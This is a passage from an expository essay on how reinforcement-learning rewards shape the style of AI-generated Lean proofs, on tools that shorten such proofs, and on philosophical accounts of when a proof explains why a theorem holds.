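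If the retrained model matches those shares, it makes 750 attempts with automation and 250 with a written argument. Lean accepts 225 of the automated attempts and 25 of the written ones, so the shares become 90% and 10%. Another round brings them to about 96% and 4%. The ratio of automated to written proofs triples each round because automation succeeds three times as often. Real training moves in smaller steps, and provers such as AlphaProof and NanoProof keep mixing in some human proofs, but the shift is still toward automation.

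The calculation favours whichever style succeeds more often, so written arguments would take over just as fast if they had the higher success rate. Automation has an advantage on easy goals because it leaves fewer chances for a mistake. If a model gets each step of a five-step argument right 80% of the time, the whole argument succeeds only 33% of the time, less often than a single call that works half the time. On hard problems, a single call is unlikely to work. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved about three times as many PutnamBench problems when it planned first, so the same reward can favour a skeleton of stated claims on such problems. It is therefore natural that its long proofs mix the two styles, using automation inside a skeleton.

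An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows how persistent such habits can be. They asked Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair shortened proofs that Lean had rejected, using the error messages. It repaired 62% of those from miniF2F, but it had learned to make proofs pass by adding to them, and the results were often longer than the proofs before shortening. Even after a program removed the tactics that did nothing, fewer than 5% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best short proof already found.

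### Rewards that use more than the verdict

When a proof attempt fails, Lean reports where the errors are. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this to score each tactic. In a rejected proof, every tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and every tactic from that error onward gets −0.1. In an accepted proof, every tactic gets 1. The method then subtracts the group's average reward, so if three of eight attempts succeed, the scores become −0.425, −0.475 and 0.625. It adds each score to the usual advantage at the tactic's first token, which is normally the tactic's name.

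This signal separates good steps from bad ones only when the proof fails. In the accepted proof with thirty steps, each needless tactic now gets its own positive score. Kim and Yun found that the average length of proofs stayed stable, although this scoring might be expected to lengthen them. The benefit was modest. With 64 attempts per problem, training raised their main model's score on the miniF2F test problems from 56.7% to 59.2%, compared with 57.9% for training on the verdict alone. With the same number of attempts, the model didn't improve on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems.

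Kim and Yun also compared two models on a problem from the 1960 IMO. The model without the extra training called `nlinarith` immediately and failed. The one trained with tactic scores first proved some intermediate facts and then called `nlinarith` successfully. Penalties for failed tactics could well encourage such preparation, though Kim and Yun call their examples anecdotal.

Their method also affects length by averaging each attempt's score over its tokens. An accepted proof of 100 tokens is reinforced ten times as strongly per token as one of 1,000, which favors short proofs. But a long failure is penalized less per token than a short one, which favors longer attempts.

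Time limits affect style too. In Kim and Yun's training, a proof that Lean couldn't check within 15 seconds counted as a failure. They also tried limits of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. Five seconds gave the worst results, since even fairly simple proofs often ran over, but 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. Kim and Yun attribute this to the tighter limit discarding overly complex proofs and pushing the model toward concise ones. So even a reward that seems to depend only on correctness can favour some styles over others. The time limit only penalises slow proofs, though, so it doesn't discourage an opaque `omega` call that finishes in half a second.

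On the day the first AlphaProof proofs appeared, Adam Topaz asked on the Lean forum whether the model shouldn't get additional rewards for shorter proofs. Another user recalled that Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, once had a similar problem with aimless play. Among other fixes, its developers added an output that predicts how many moves are left in the game.

NanoProof's reward is the negative of the proof's depth, which is the number of tactics on the longest path from the theorem to a closed goal. Its critic predicts the remaining depth. A chain of thirty tactics scores −30, the same proof cut to three tactics scores −3, and a single tactic scores −1, the best possible. Once NanoProof has a one-tactic proof, it spends less time on that theorem because the score can't improve.

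Penalising proof depth discourages long chains of needless steps, but it also favours two other features of brute-force proofs. A single call to heavy automation scores best, and splitting into cases is barely penalised. A split into four hundred cases, each closed by one tactic, has the same depth as a split into two. Kripner and Straka want the reward to encourage branching, which helps the search but not anyone who has to read through all the cases.

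The depth reward did not eliminate unneeded tactics either. Kripner and Straka's program could shorten 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic in the training run that already used this reward. The search also discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in a representative run. However, it compares goals as text, ignoring only the names and order of the hypotheses, so swapping two terms in a sum produces a goal that counts as new. This helps to explain why a proof can contain many swaps. The shortening program starts again from the beginning after every successful deletion, because removing one tactic can make another removable. NanoProof then trains only on the shortened proofs, so unneeded tactics are less likely to spread from one round to the next.

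### Training a model to shorten proofs

Proofs can also be shortened in a separate step, after the prover has finished. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite existing Lean proofs according to a chosen criterion, such as length or a more declarative structure, and gave the model the goals that remained after each tactic. This made human-written proofs substantially shorter, but according to Gu and colleagues, such methods are ineffective on the much longer proofs that reinforcement learning produces.

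Gu and colleagues therefore trained a model to shorten proofs. Their system, ProofOptimizer, first runs a linter, a simple checking program that removes tactics that leave the goal unchanged. A language model with 7 billion parameters then proposes shorter versions. The system gives the shortest version that Lean accepts back to the model and repeats the process.

Nobody had a large collection of proofs paired with shorter versions, so the team designed the training to work without one. They broke written solutions into 518,000 small theorems and threw out those that a list of automatic tactics could prove. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of the rest, and the team trained a model to shorten these proofs. In one form of training, the model proposed four shorter versions of each proof and learned from the shortest valid one if it was at least 20% shorter than the original.

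The other form was reinforcement learning with a reward for brevity. Write |x| for the length of the original proof in tokens and |y| for the length of the new one. If Lean accepts the new proof and it is no longer than the old one, the reward is

(|x| − |y|) / |x|

and otherwise it is 0. (The paper prints the two lengths in the numerator the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Take again eight attempts with three successes, this time at shortening a proof of 100 tokens. If the valid versions have 80, 50 and 20 tokens, their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average over all eight attempts is 0.1875, so the advantages are 0.0125, 0.3125 and 0.6125. Under the correctness-only reward all three would have received 0.625. Now the version with 80 tokens gets almost no encouragement, and a valid proof of 120 tokens would count as a failure.

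Gu and colleagues tested the system on 194 miniF2F proofs and 75 PutnamBench proofs, all by Goedel-Prover-V2. For the repeated shortening they used the model from the first form of training. The other was better when it had a single attempt, but its attempts resembled one another too closely for many of them to help much. The mean length in tokens fell as follows:

| Stage | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
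|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 334 | 1,468 |
| After the linter | 302 | 1,359 |
| After 1 round of 64 attempts | 144 | 1,123 |
| After 6 rounds of 64 attempts | 104 | 969 |
| After 2 more rounds of 1,024 attempts | 75 | 811 |

The linter accounts for little of this, so most of the removable material did change the goal in some way, but a shorter proof existed.

Gu and colleagues give the average reduction as 87.9% for miniF2F and 57.2% for PutnamBench, but the mean lengths in the table fell by only 78% and 45%. The first figures average the percentage reduction of each proof, while the second compare mean lengths before and after, which gives long proofs more weight. If one proof shrinks from 100 tokens to 5 and another from 1,000 to 300, the reductions are 95% and 70%, an average of 82.5%. But the combined length falls from 1,100 tokens to 305, a drop of only 72%, because the longer proof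 contributes most of the tokens. Half of the miniF2F proofs have at most 167 tokens, while the longest has 2,980. Short proofs often shrink to almost nothing and long ones shrink by a smaller percentage, so the average reduction per proof is higher than the reduction in mean length.

ProofOptimizer's hardest test was shortening Seed-Prover's proofs of four problems from the 2025 IMO, one of which ran to more than 4,000 lines. It removed between 44% and 54% of the tokens, using about 3,000 GPU hours per problem. It shortened each lemma's proof separately and left the lemma statements unchanged, so someone who reads only the statements to follow the argument will find the short version no different from the long one. It didn't look for unnecessary lemmas or a better way to divide up the proof.

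Shorter proofs may also make slightly better training data. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on proofs averaging 147 tokens and another on shortened versions of the same proofs, averaging 85. The second did about 2% better on miniF2F. This small gain comes from a preliminary experiment, but it suggests that retraining could spread brevity in the same way that it spreads clutter.

### When shorter is clearer and when it isn't

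Gu and colleagues measure simplicity by length because a program can compute it. Their count ignores comments and the length of names, so the model gains nothing by cutting text that is there only for the reader. Whether the remaining text becomes clearer varies widely between proofs.

A good case is Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

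Goedel-Prover-V2 proved this with one `nlinarith` call and 18 hints. ProofOptimizer cut the list to six, and the checking time fell from 5.6 seconds to 1.2. Three of the remaining hints are the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a. The others state that the products of any two of a + b − c, b + c − a and c + a − b are positive, which follows from the triangle inequality. These are exactly the ingredients of a short certificate. Twice the left side of the inequality is equal to

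(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(a − b)²
+ (b + c − a)(c + a − b)(b − c)²
+ (c + a − b)(a + b − c)(c − a)²

and none of the three terms can be negative. Each term is a product of two hints, so `nlinarith` can form it directly. With 18 hints a reader would have had little chance of spotting this identity. With six it takes some patience but no great insight.

Shortening also helped with the 1960 IMO problem. Part of the task is to show that x < 45/8 whenever

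4x² / (1 − √(1 + 2x))² < 2x + 9

ProofOptimizer shortened the proof from 330 tokens to 125. The main claim it kept, that the fraction on the left equals (1 + √(1 + 2x))², is the step a person would want to see. If s is the square root, the inequality becomes (1 + s)² < s² + 8, so s < 7/2 and x < 45/8. The longer proof also contained the equation for the fraction, but among many others.

In other proofs the useful lines are the first to go. One miniF2F problem gives three equations,

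3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19

and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original proof has 214 tokens and is long-winded but easy to follow. It derives b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, then a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies. The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The shortened proof no longer states the values of b and c, and `nlinarith` proves what remains. For the first line, `linarith` uses the fact that four times the first equation minus the other two gives 10a = −40, but these multipliers are in the proof term, not the file. The new proof is 95% shorter, but most people who wanted to understand the solution would choose the original.

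Shortening the proof of Problem A2 from the 2015 Putnam caused a similar loss. The problem's sequence starts with 1 and 2, and each later term is four times the previous one minus the one before that. Part of the proof is to show that 181 divides term 2015, counting from 0. The original proof includes the fact that moving ten places along the sequence changes only the sign of the remainder on division by 181. Since 181 divides term 5, which is 362, it also divides terms 15, 25 and so on up to 2015. The shortened proof, with 82 tokens instead of 324, omits the fact about the sign, which explains this pattern. It uses induction to go straight from each of these terms to the next and leaves the ten steps in between to `simp_all` and `omega`.

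Sometimes neither the long proof nor the short one explains the result. In another problem, x is a negative whole number and 24x leaves a remainder of 15 on division by 1199. The claim is that x is at most −449. Goedel-Prover-V2 checked every value from −448 to −1. ProofOptimizer replaced the whole proof with `omega`, which is five times as fast. Goedel-Prover-V2 hadn't found this shorter proof in 64 attempts. The result holds because 24 · 50 = 1200, which is one more than 1199. Multiplying 24x by 50 therefore shows that x leaves the same remainder as 15 · 50 = 750, and the largest negative number that does so is 750 − 1199 = −449. The short proof is better in most practical respects, but neither proof contains this argument.

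A reward for brevity can produce more brute force. Suppose m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and the claim is that m + n is at least 72. The original proof tries every m up to 71, but uses a quick `omega` test to eliminate 69 of the 71 values before trying any n. ProofOptimizer shortened the proof by removing that test. The new proof goes through all of the roughly 5,000 pairs, and its checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. A person would use neither method, and would instead write the numbers as 8a and 8b, where ab must be 14, so the smallest possible sum is 8(2 + 7) = 72. In a different case, the shortened proof writes out a sum of 98 terms where the original used a formula, and takes 10.8 seconds to check instead of 0.9.

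Most shortened proofs became faster, with 114 of the 194 from miniF2F speeding up by more than 10%. To deal with the exceptions, Gu and colleagues ran the same procedure with Lean's own count of the work it does as the target. This eliminated the slow proofs, and the average length on miniF2F ended at 96 tokens instead of 75. Lean's count still measures the computer's effort, and the single `omega` call does well on both that count and length.

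To measure structure more directly, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a small model separately for three goals: fewer tactics, fewer lemmas mentioned by name, and more independent subproofs, such as those that `have` introduces. Each goal can easily be met without improving a proof's structure. In one of their examples, the search for fewer tactics reduces a human proof, which takes pairs apart and reassembles them, to little more than `simp_all` and `aesop`. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the count of named lemmas falls if `simp` or `omega` uses the same facts without naming them. A simple count of subproofs would reward empty claims, like DeepSeek-Prover-V2's statement that cos(2π/7) equals itself, so their measure has rules to exclude trivial and duplicate subproofs. They describe all three measures as proxies that human reviewers have not validated.

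More recent work has moved toward maintenance. *Lean Refactor* (2026) rewrites proofs for several objectives at once, using a collection of known strategies. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) treats source length, checking cost and compatibility with different versions of Lean as separate properties, and takes its 60 test problems from a collection that specifies which versions each proof must work in. Such a requirement would have caught AlphaProof's Putnam proof that stopped working. All of these properties matter to library maintainers, and a program can measure each of them, but nobody has yet found a way for a program to measure whether a person can follow the argument.

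### Cleaning up a proof and finding a better one

In the 2024 discussion, Andy Jiang suggested training a separate network to improve AlphaProof's proofs, which he thought would be easier than finding them. Jason Gross disagreed, using Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If it is restricted to numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, there are finitely many cases, so a brute-force proof exists in principle, though no computer could carry it out. Gross argued that shortening this proof to the length of the theorem's real proof would be about as hard as proving the theorem itself.

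Jason Rute replied that by cleaning up he had meant making a proof more idiomatic and understandable, not finding a completely different one. Gross accepted the distinction. Both were right about their own task, and later experiments are consistent with this. Deleting needless steps and surplus hints works well and takes fairly little effort, but none of these deletions replaced the search through 448 values of x with the observation that 24 · 50 is one more than 1199.

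An enumeration may contain no unnecessary steps to delete. If a proof checks every case, removing any one check makes it invalid, so making the proof much shorter requires an idea. In Gross's example, it is enough to consider a, b and c with no common factor, since any common factor can be divided out. That removes many cases but still leaves far too many. To remove the rest, a system would have to rediscover the general proof, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to find.

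The choice of measure also matters. Gross proposed aiming for the shortest possible proof or, slightly better, the proof term that takes the least computation to check. Neither goal requires human examples, whereas learning to write idiomatic proofs presumably does. But a brute-force proof may already be as short as possible when counted in tokens. A finite check can be written as the single word `decide`, which a reward for brevity cannot shorten. A reward for reducing the computation needed for checking would favour the general argument over the enumeration, but only once a search had found it.

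## Whether such a proof shows why the theorem holds

For every whole number n, 6 divides n³ − n. If n leaves the remainder r on division by 6, then n³ − n leaves the same remainder as r³ − r. It is therefore enough to check six values, and Lean does this with one word:

```lean
example : ∀ r : Nat, r < 6 → (r*r*r - r) % 6 = 0 := by
  decide
```

`decide` computes r³ − r for r = 0 to 5, gets 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, and confirms that each is a multiple of 6.

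A textbook would more likely write n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so 6 divides the product.

Both proofs are correct and easy to read, yet many people would say that only the factorization shows why the theorem holds. The general argument against brute-force tactic proofs goes like this:

1. An explanatory proof must do more than establish that its theorem is true.
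2. What it must add is X.
3. Brute-force tactic proofs lack X.

It would follow that they do not explain. Whether the argument works depends on what X is, and philosophers disagree about that.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (Lange, 2016) quotes the Port-Royal Logic of 1662, which complains that proofs by contradiction force us to agree without telling us why. This is a weak objection to `linarith` proofs of inequalities. They work by contradiction, so by that standard none of them would explain anything, but the multipliers they use also give a direct proof.

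### What the factorization adds

The philosopher Mark Steiner began the modern debate in 1978. He rejected several proposed criteria for an explanatory proof, including generality and ease of visualization. Another, mentioned in the post *explanations of mathematical explanation*, was that the proof could have led someone to discover the theorem. By this criterion, the case check for n³ − n would oddly count as the better explanation, because someone who computed 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120 would probably notice that they are all multiples of 6 before thinking of a factorization.

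Steiner's own answer was a characterizing property, one that sets an object apart from the others in some family. *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002) summarizes his view as requiring that the proof refer to such a property and that it be evident that the result depends on it. The test is to replace the object with another member of the family and see what happens to the theorem.

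The factorization does well on this test. Its characterizing property is that n³ − n is a product of three consecutive integers, and the natural family consists of products of k consecutive integers. The guaranteed divisor is 6 for three factors, 24 for four, 120 for five, and in general k!, the product of the numbers from 1 to k. The argument needs some adjustment as k grows. Four consecutive integers include a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 4, which guarantees only a factor of 12, and the missing factor of 2 comes from the other even number. For general k, a counting argument is easier. The product of the k consecutive numbers ending at m, divided by k!, is the number of ways to choose k objects from m, which must be a whole number. For n = 5, the product is 4 · 5 · 6 = 120, and 120/6 = 20 is the number of ways to choose three objects from six.

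The case check can be repeated for larger k, with 24 remainders for k = 4, 120 for k = 5 and more than 3.6 million for k = 10. Every check would succeed, but none would give a reason to expect the next one to succeed.

The weak point of Steiner's account is that he did not define "family". The expression n³ − n also belongs to the family n² − n, n³ − n, n⁴ − n and so on. In this family, p divides nᵖ − n whenever p is prime, by a theorem of Fermat. The pattern fails for the exponent 4, since 2⁴ − 2 = 14 is not a multiple of 4. The factorization helps little here, because n⁵ − n factors as (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1), which is not a product of five consecutive integers. So whether the proof has the generality Steiner wanted depends on which family is considered, and the theorem does not determine the choice.

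Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), connects explanation with how widely an argument applies. One of his examples is the theorem that a smooth function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must be zero somewhere between them. A drawing makes this obvious, since the curve has to cross the axis. The mathematician Bernard Bolzano agreed that the drawing was convincing but denied that it gave the reason, because it used facts about curves to establish a fact about numbers. The later proof, based on properties of the real numbers, also covers functions that are continuous but not smooth. Kitcher argues that an explanatory derivation resembles derivations of more general results, while one that does not explain works only for the case at hand. The factorization is the explanatory proof by this test too.

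Kitcher's full theory is less favorable to the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that the best way to organize our knowledge is the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, provided that the patterns are strict enough. "Check every remainder" is a single strict pattern, because it leaves no choice about what to do. It settles every question about whether a fixed number always divides a given polynomial with whole-number coefficients. It proves that 6 divides n³ + 5n and that 30 divides n⁵ − n, whereas someone using factorizations would have to find a new one each time. `omega` and `nlinarith` likewise each apply one method to thousands of theorems. If we measure unification by counting patterns, brute-force tactic proofs have plenty of it, and step 3 of the argument is false.

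That seems more a problem for the measure than a point in favor of `decide`. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar result from Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu, who applied Kitcher's theory to three methods of proof in algebra. The theory's results about which methods explain conflicted with the judgments of mathematicians in the field. This objection is weaker against Kitcher's simpler remark about arguments that extend to more general results.

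Lange starts from what is striking about a theorem. On a calculator keypad, take the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal and type them forward and then backward, as in 123321 or 951159. This gives sixteen numbers, all multiples of 37. Dividing each by 37 proves it but makes it look like a coincidence. However, the three digits are always of the form a, a + d and a + 2d, and the resulting number works out to

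1221(91a + 10d), where 1221 = 3 · 11 · 37

We are struck that all sixteen numbers share a factor, and this proof derives that factor from something else they share. On this account, factoring n³ − n explains the result better than six separate computations that happen to agree, because the factorization treats every n alike.

Another of Lange's examples involves a long calculation and no cases. If a coin lands heads with probability p, where p is picked at random between 0 and 1, and the coin is tossed 2,000 times, then every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely, with a chance of 1/2001. One proof integrates by parts repeatedly until nearly everything cancels. The mathematician Paul Zeitz found that this proof did not really explain the answer. In the proof he preferred, each toss is decided by another random number between 0 and 1, and the coin lands heads if that number is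 below p. There are then 2,001 random numbers, including p, and the number of heads is how many of the others lie below p. Since p is equally likely to hold any rank among them, from smallest to largest, every count is equally likely. Many `nlinarith` proofs resemble the integral, in that the reader can confirm that the terms cancel but cannot see why they should.

For Lange, the distinction between explaining a theorem and merely proving it arises only when some feature of the result stands out. Many of the theorems on which provers train have no such feature. For example, −449 is the largest negative integer x for which 24x leaves a remainder of 15 on division by 1199. Nothing about −449 is striking, so on this view a proof that checks the 448 negative integers above it leaves nothing unexplained. That is hard to accept, because the fact that 24 · 50 is one more than 1199 does seem to explain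 the answer, even though the answer puzzled nobody beforehand.

Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* agrees that brute-force computations don't explain, but attributes this to how hard they are for the mind to grasp. If this means they are hard to follow, the theorem that n³ − n is always divisible by 6 is a counterexample, because checking it with six small computations is at least as easy as following the factorization.

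A third proof of the same theorem, by induction, is harder to classify. When n goes up by 1, n³ − n grows by 3n(n + 1). One of n and n + 1 is even, so the growth is always a multiple of 6, and since the sequence starts at 0, every term is a multiple of 6. Lange has argued that proofs by induction generally do not explain why their theorems hold. This proof could instead start at n = 5 and work both upward and downward. The fact about 5 would then help explain the fact about 1, while in the usual version the fact about 1 helps explain the fact about 5, and explanations should not be circular. Alan Baker and others have replied that the two-way version isn't on a par with ordinary induction. The induction for n³ − n treats all numbers alike, unlike the case check, but it shows a reader only that each step preserves divisibility by 6. The reader would not guess from it that k! divides every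 product of k consecutive integers.

### Explanation for whom?

Some people reject step 1. Lange mentions that the mathematician David Gale once denied any difference between explanatory and other proofs, but later changed his mind. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that the difference depends on context, because the same proof can answer some people's questions and leave other people's open.

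Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos made this testable. They regard an explanation as whatever produces understanding, and they drew on psychology to predict what a proof needs for that. It should direct attention to the important part, help the reader organize the information, and avoid overloading working memory. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's ten-page Olympiad proof does badly on all three, with seven important claims scattered among more than a hundred. An edited version that named those seven and put them first would explain more, even though the mathematics would be the same. On Steiner's account, editing is not enough, because no rearrangement of six computations will produce a factorization.

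Each view seems right about a different proof. The ten-page proof contains the useful claims, but the reader needs help finding them. The one-word proof about n³ − n needs no editing, but it lacks a piece of mathematics.

D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, raises a different objection to the argument, that explanation does not have to come from proofs. His main example is also one of Kitcher's. Mathematicians used a separate trick for each degree to find formulas for the roots of equations up to degree four, but Joseph-Louis Lagrange and others felt that these tricks did not show why such formulas existed. Évariste Galois later gave a general criterion for when an equation has such a formula. Kitcher attributes the explanation to a proof drawn from Galois's theory, while D'Alessandro disputes that the explanation centers on a proof.

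If D'Alessandro is right, a library can contain a brute-force proof of a theorem and an explanation of it elsewhere. Someone who knows that k! divides every product of k consecutive integers, and who recognizes n³ − n as such a product, understands the theorem regardless of which proof the library contains. A prover's brute-force proof is therefore less of a concern when the theorem belongs to a well-developed area than when it is an isolated competition problem, where there is often nothing besides the proof to explain the result.

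### When checking cases is the reason

No sum of two squares leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. This, too, takes Lean one word:

```lean
example : ∀ a : Nat, a < 4 → ∀ b : Nat, b < 4 →
    (a*a + b*b) % 4 ≠ 3 := by
  decide
```

`decide` checks sixteen pairs of remainders. A person needs only the earlier fact that even squares leave remainder 0 and odd squares leave remainder 1, so the remainders of two squares add up to 0, 1 or 2, and never to 3.

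This is still a proof by cases, but it is hard to think of a better explanation of the theorem. The remainder is the number of odd terms in the sum, and a sum with two terms can't have three odd ones.

The proof also passes the tests that the case check for n³ − n failed. The same argument gives new theorems when the modulus and the number of squares are changed. Squares leave only remainders 0, 1 or 4 on division by 8, and no three of these add up to 7 or 15, so numbers such as 7, 15 and 23 are never sums of three squares. Cubes leave remainders 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so sums of three cubes never leave 4 or 5. The proof can therefore be varied in the way Steiner asked for, and it has the kind of reach Kitcher asked for. It also meets Lange's criterion, because the striking feature of the result is a missing remainder, and the proof traces it to remainders missing among the squares themselves.

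A whole number is a sum of two squares exactly when every prime factor that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4 occurs an even number of times. This deeper theorem explains why 21 isn't a sum of two squares even though it leaves a remainder of 1, which remainders on division by 4 cannot explain. But it answers a larger question than why a sum of two squares never leaves a remainder of 3. Using it here would replace a reason that anyone can see with a much harder one.

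Step 3 is false as a general claim, because a proof that rests on enumeration can explain its theorem. The number of cases doesn't determine whether a proof explains either, since the proof about n³ − n has only six. In the proof about squares, the reason each case holds is also the reason for dividing the cases that way. Even and odd numbers behave differently when squared, and the theorem is about that difference. The six remainders in the proof about n³ − n come from the number 6 in the statement, and each computation succeeds on its own. The sixteen pairs in the Lean version are somewhere in between, because they contain the explanatory argument, but a reader has to notice that only the parity of a and b matters.

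### The four-color theorem

Philosophers have discussed long case checks mostly in connection with the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions have different colors. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the method, which goes back to a failed proof by Alfred Kempe in 1879. If some maps needed a fifth color, there would be a smallest such map, and it would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. For each arrangement, mathematicians show that a four-coloring of what remains after its removal leads to a four-coloring of the whole map. Therefore no map needs a fifth color.

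Kempe's list for the four color theorem was short, but his recoloring step failed for a region with five neighbors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 list had 1,482 arrangements, which a computer checked. A 1997 proof needed 633.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 paper, the best-known philosophical response to the four-color proof. Tymoczko held that a traditional proof convinces people, can be written in a formal system and is surveyable, meaning a person can look it over. Nobody could work through the four-color calculations in a lifetime, so mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on a computer, and their trust in computers came from experience. Tymoczko concluded that an experiment had filled a gap in the proof, and that this was the first mathematical theorem known partly from experience.

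Several philosophers replied within a year. Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An argument too long for anyone to follow may give reason to worry about mistakes, but it is not a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that long hand calculations also rely on experience, so the computer had changed nothing in principle. Swart (1980) maintained that mathematical truths do not depend on experience, however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

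Teller's distinction has held up well. Much of the worry in 1979 was about hidden errors, and a proof assistant has since checked the whole four-color argument, including the computation. With that worry mostly gone, another complaint is easier to see. Carsten Thomassen, a graph theorist who helped produce a new computer proof posted in March 2026, has no doubt that the theorem is true. Yet he told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it. He must be looking for something besides the theorem's truth, which is good evidence for step 1.

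Tymoczko also used the word "survey" in two senses, which Secco and Pereira separate using O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can verify each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together are enough. The four-color proof is only globally surveyable. Nobody can check all the arrangements by hand, but anyone can understand why a complete list of removable arrangements would settle the theorem. A kernel provides the equivalent of local surveyability for any Lean proof, but not global surveyability. By this standard, although AlphaProof's proof of the 2024 Problem 6 is far shorter than the four-color proof, it is harder to understand because it has many case splits and no visible plan.

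Edward Swart also argued, as Secco and Pereira report, that if the four-color proof does not explain why its theorem holds, then no proof by exhaustion does. All such proofs list the cases, show that the list is complete and check each case, and they differ only in size. The proof about two squares is a proof by exhaustion, and it seems to explain why its theorem holds. Swart's principle would then imply that the four-color proof does too, which few people who work on the theorem believe. It is more plausible that the principle is wrong. The plan of the four-color proof explains why checking the arrangements is enough, but each arrangement passes because of its own calculation, and the proof gives no reason why they all pass.

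The length of a proof is a poor guide to whether it shows why the theorem holds. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* mentions two computer proofs at opposite extremes of length. The 1996 solution of the Robbins conjecture in algebra took up half a page, but its substitutions were so strange that nobody had found them in 60 years. The 2016 solution of the Pythagorean triples problem took up 200 terabytes. That problem asks whether one can color the whole numbers red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² is all one color. Such a coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The 200-terabyte proof is too long for anyone to read, but everyone can understand that it works by ruling out all the colorings. A patient person can verify every line of the half-page proof without seeing where the lines came from.

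There may be no good reason why the limit is 7,825. Appel and Haken raised this possibility for their own theorem. They thought that someone might eventually find a short proof, but also that none might exist, which would make theirs a new type of theorem, one with no traditional proof. A brute-force proof of such a theorem couldn't be faulted for leaving out the reason it holds, because there would be no reason beyond the cases. But we can't tell from a brute-force proof whether a better argument exists.

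### What a checked file reveals

A checked proof is informative even when it doesn't explain why the theorem holds. Lean can list the lemmas and axioms a proof depends on. A user can delete a hypothesis and run the file again to see whether the proof needed it. This test would have exposed the invalid DeepSeek proof about tables of 1s and −1s.

The file also contains witnesses, the particular objects that a proof uses to show that something exists or to make an argument work. Two examples from AlphaProof are the number ab + 1 in its solution of the 2024 Problem 2 and its formula for f in the problem about arctangents. Constants are informative too. For example, a person who knows that 181 divides term 5 of the Putnam sequence can reconstruct most of the argument.

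The proof doesn't indicate how important any of this information is. In AlphaProof's file, ab + 1 is one expression among many, next to an induction on 12. A proof can also use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need, such as the triangle condition in the 1964 inequality.

How far a result extends is the most valuable information a proof file leaves out. Experiments can help a little. Replacing 6 by 12 in the statement about n³ − n makes `decide` fail at r = 2, where the value is 6, so 6 is the largest divisor that works. Adding a third square to the sum of two squares makes `decide` fail because 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Such tests are quick and show where a theorem stops being true, but they help much less in finding a generalization like k!, because one has to think of the right family before testing it.

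### Extracting more from a finished proof

If a proof contains so much that it doesn't state, perhaps someone can extract it afterward. The logician Georg Kreisel proposed this in the 1950s. He asked, as quoted in Kohlenbach and Oliva's survey of the field, what more we know when we have proved a theorem by restricted means than when we merely know that it is true. Kohlenbach (2022), in *Kreisel’s ‘shift of emphasis’ and contemporary proof mining*, also quotes Kreisel's view that validity is "only a small part of the significant knowledge contained in the proof".

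This question gave rise to a field called proof mining. It typically deals with theorems of the form "for every n there is an m" whose proofs show that m exists but not how large it is. Logicians have methods for transforming such a proof, step by step, into one that gives a bound on m or a procedure for finding it. One of Kreisel's early examples was the theorem that the number of primes up to n and a standard estimate of that number overtake each other infinitely often. J. E. Littlewood's proof did not seem to show how far one must go to reach the next crossing, but Kreisel explained how to extract a bound from it. Horst Luckhardt later did the same for Roth's theorem that only finitely many fractions come unusually close to certain irrational numbers. His analysis gave the first polynomial bounds on the number of such fractions.

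Kohlenbach and others have applied such methods widely in analysis, and many of the bounds they found are the only ones known. The methods can work even on proofs that do not look computational. One such proof, by Heinz Bauschke, used a lot of abstract theory with no apparent numerical content, and Kohlenbach still obtained an explicit polynomial rate of convergence from it.

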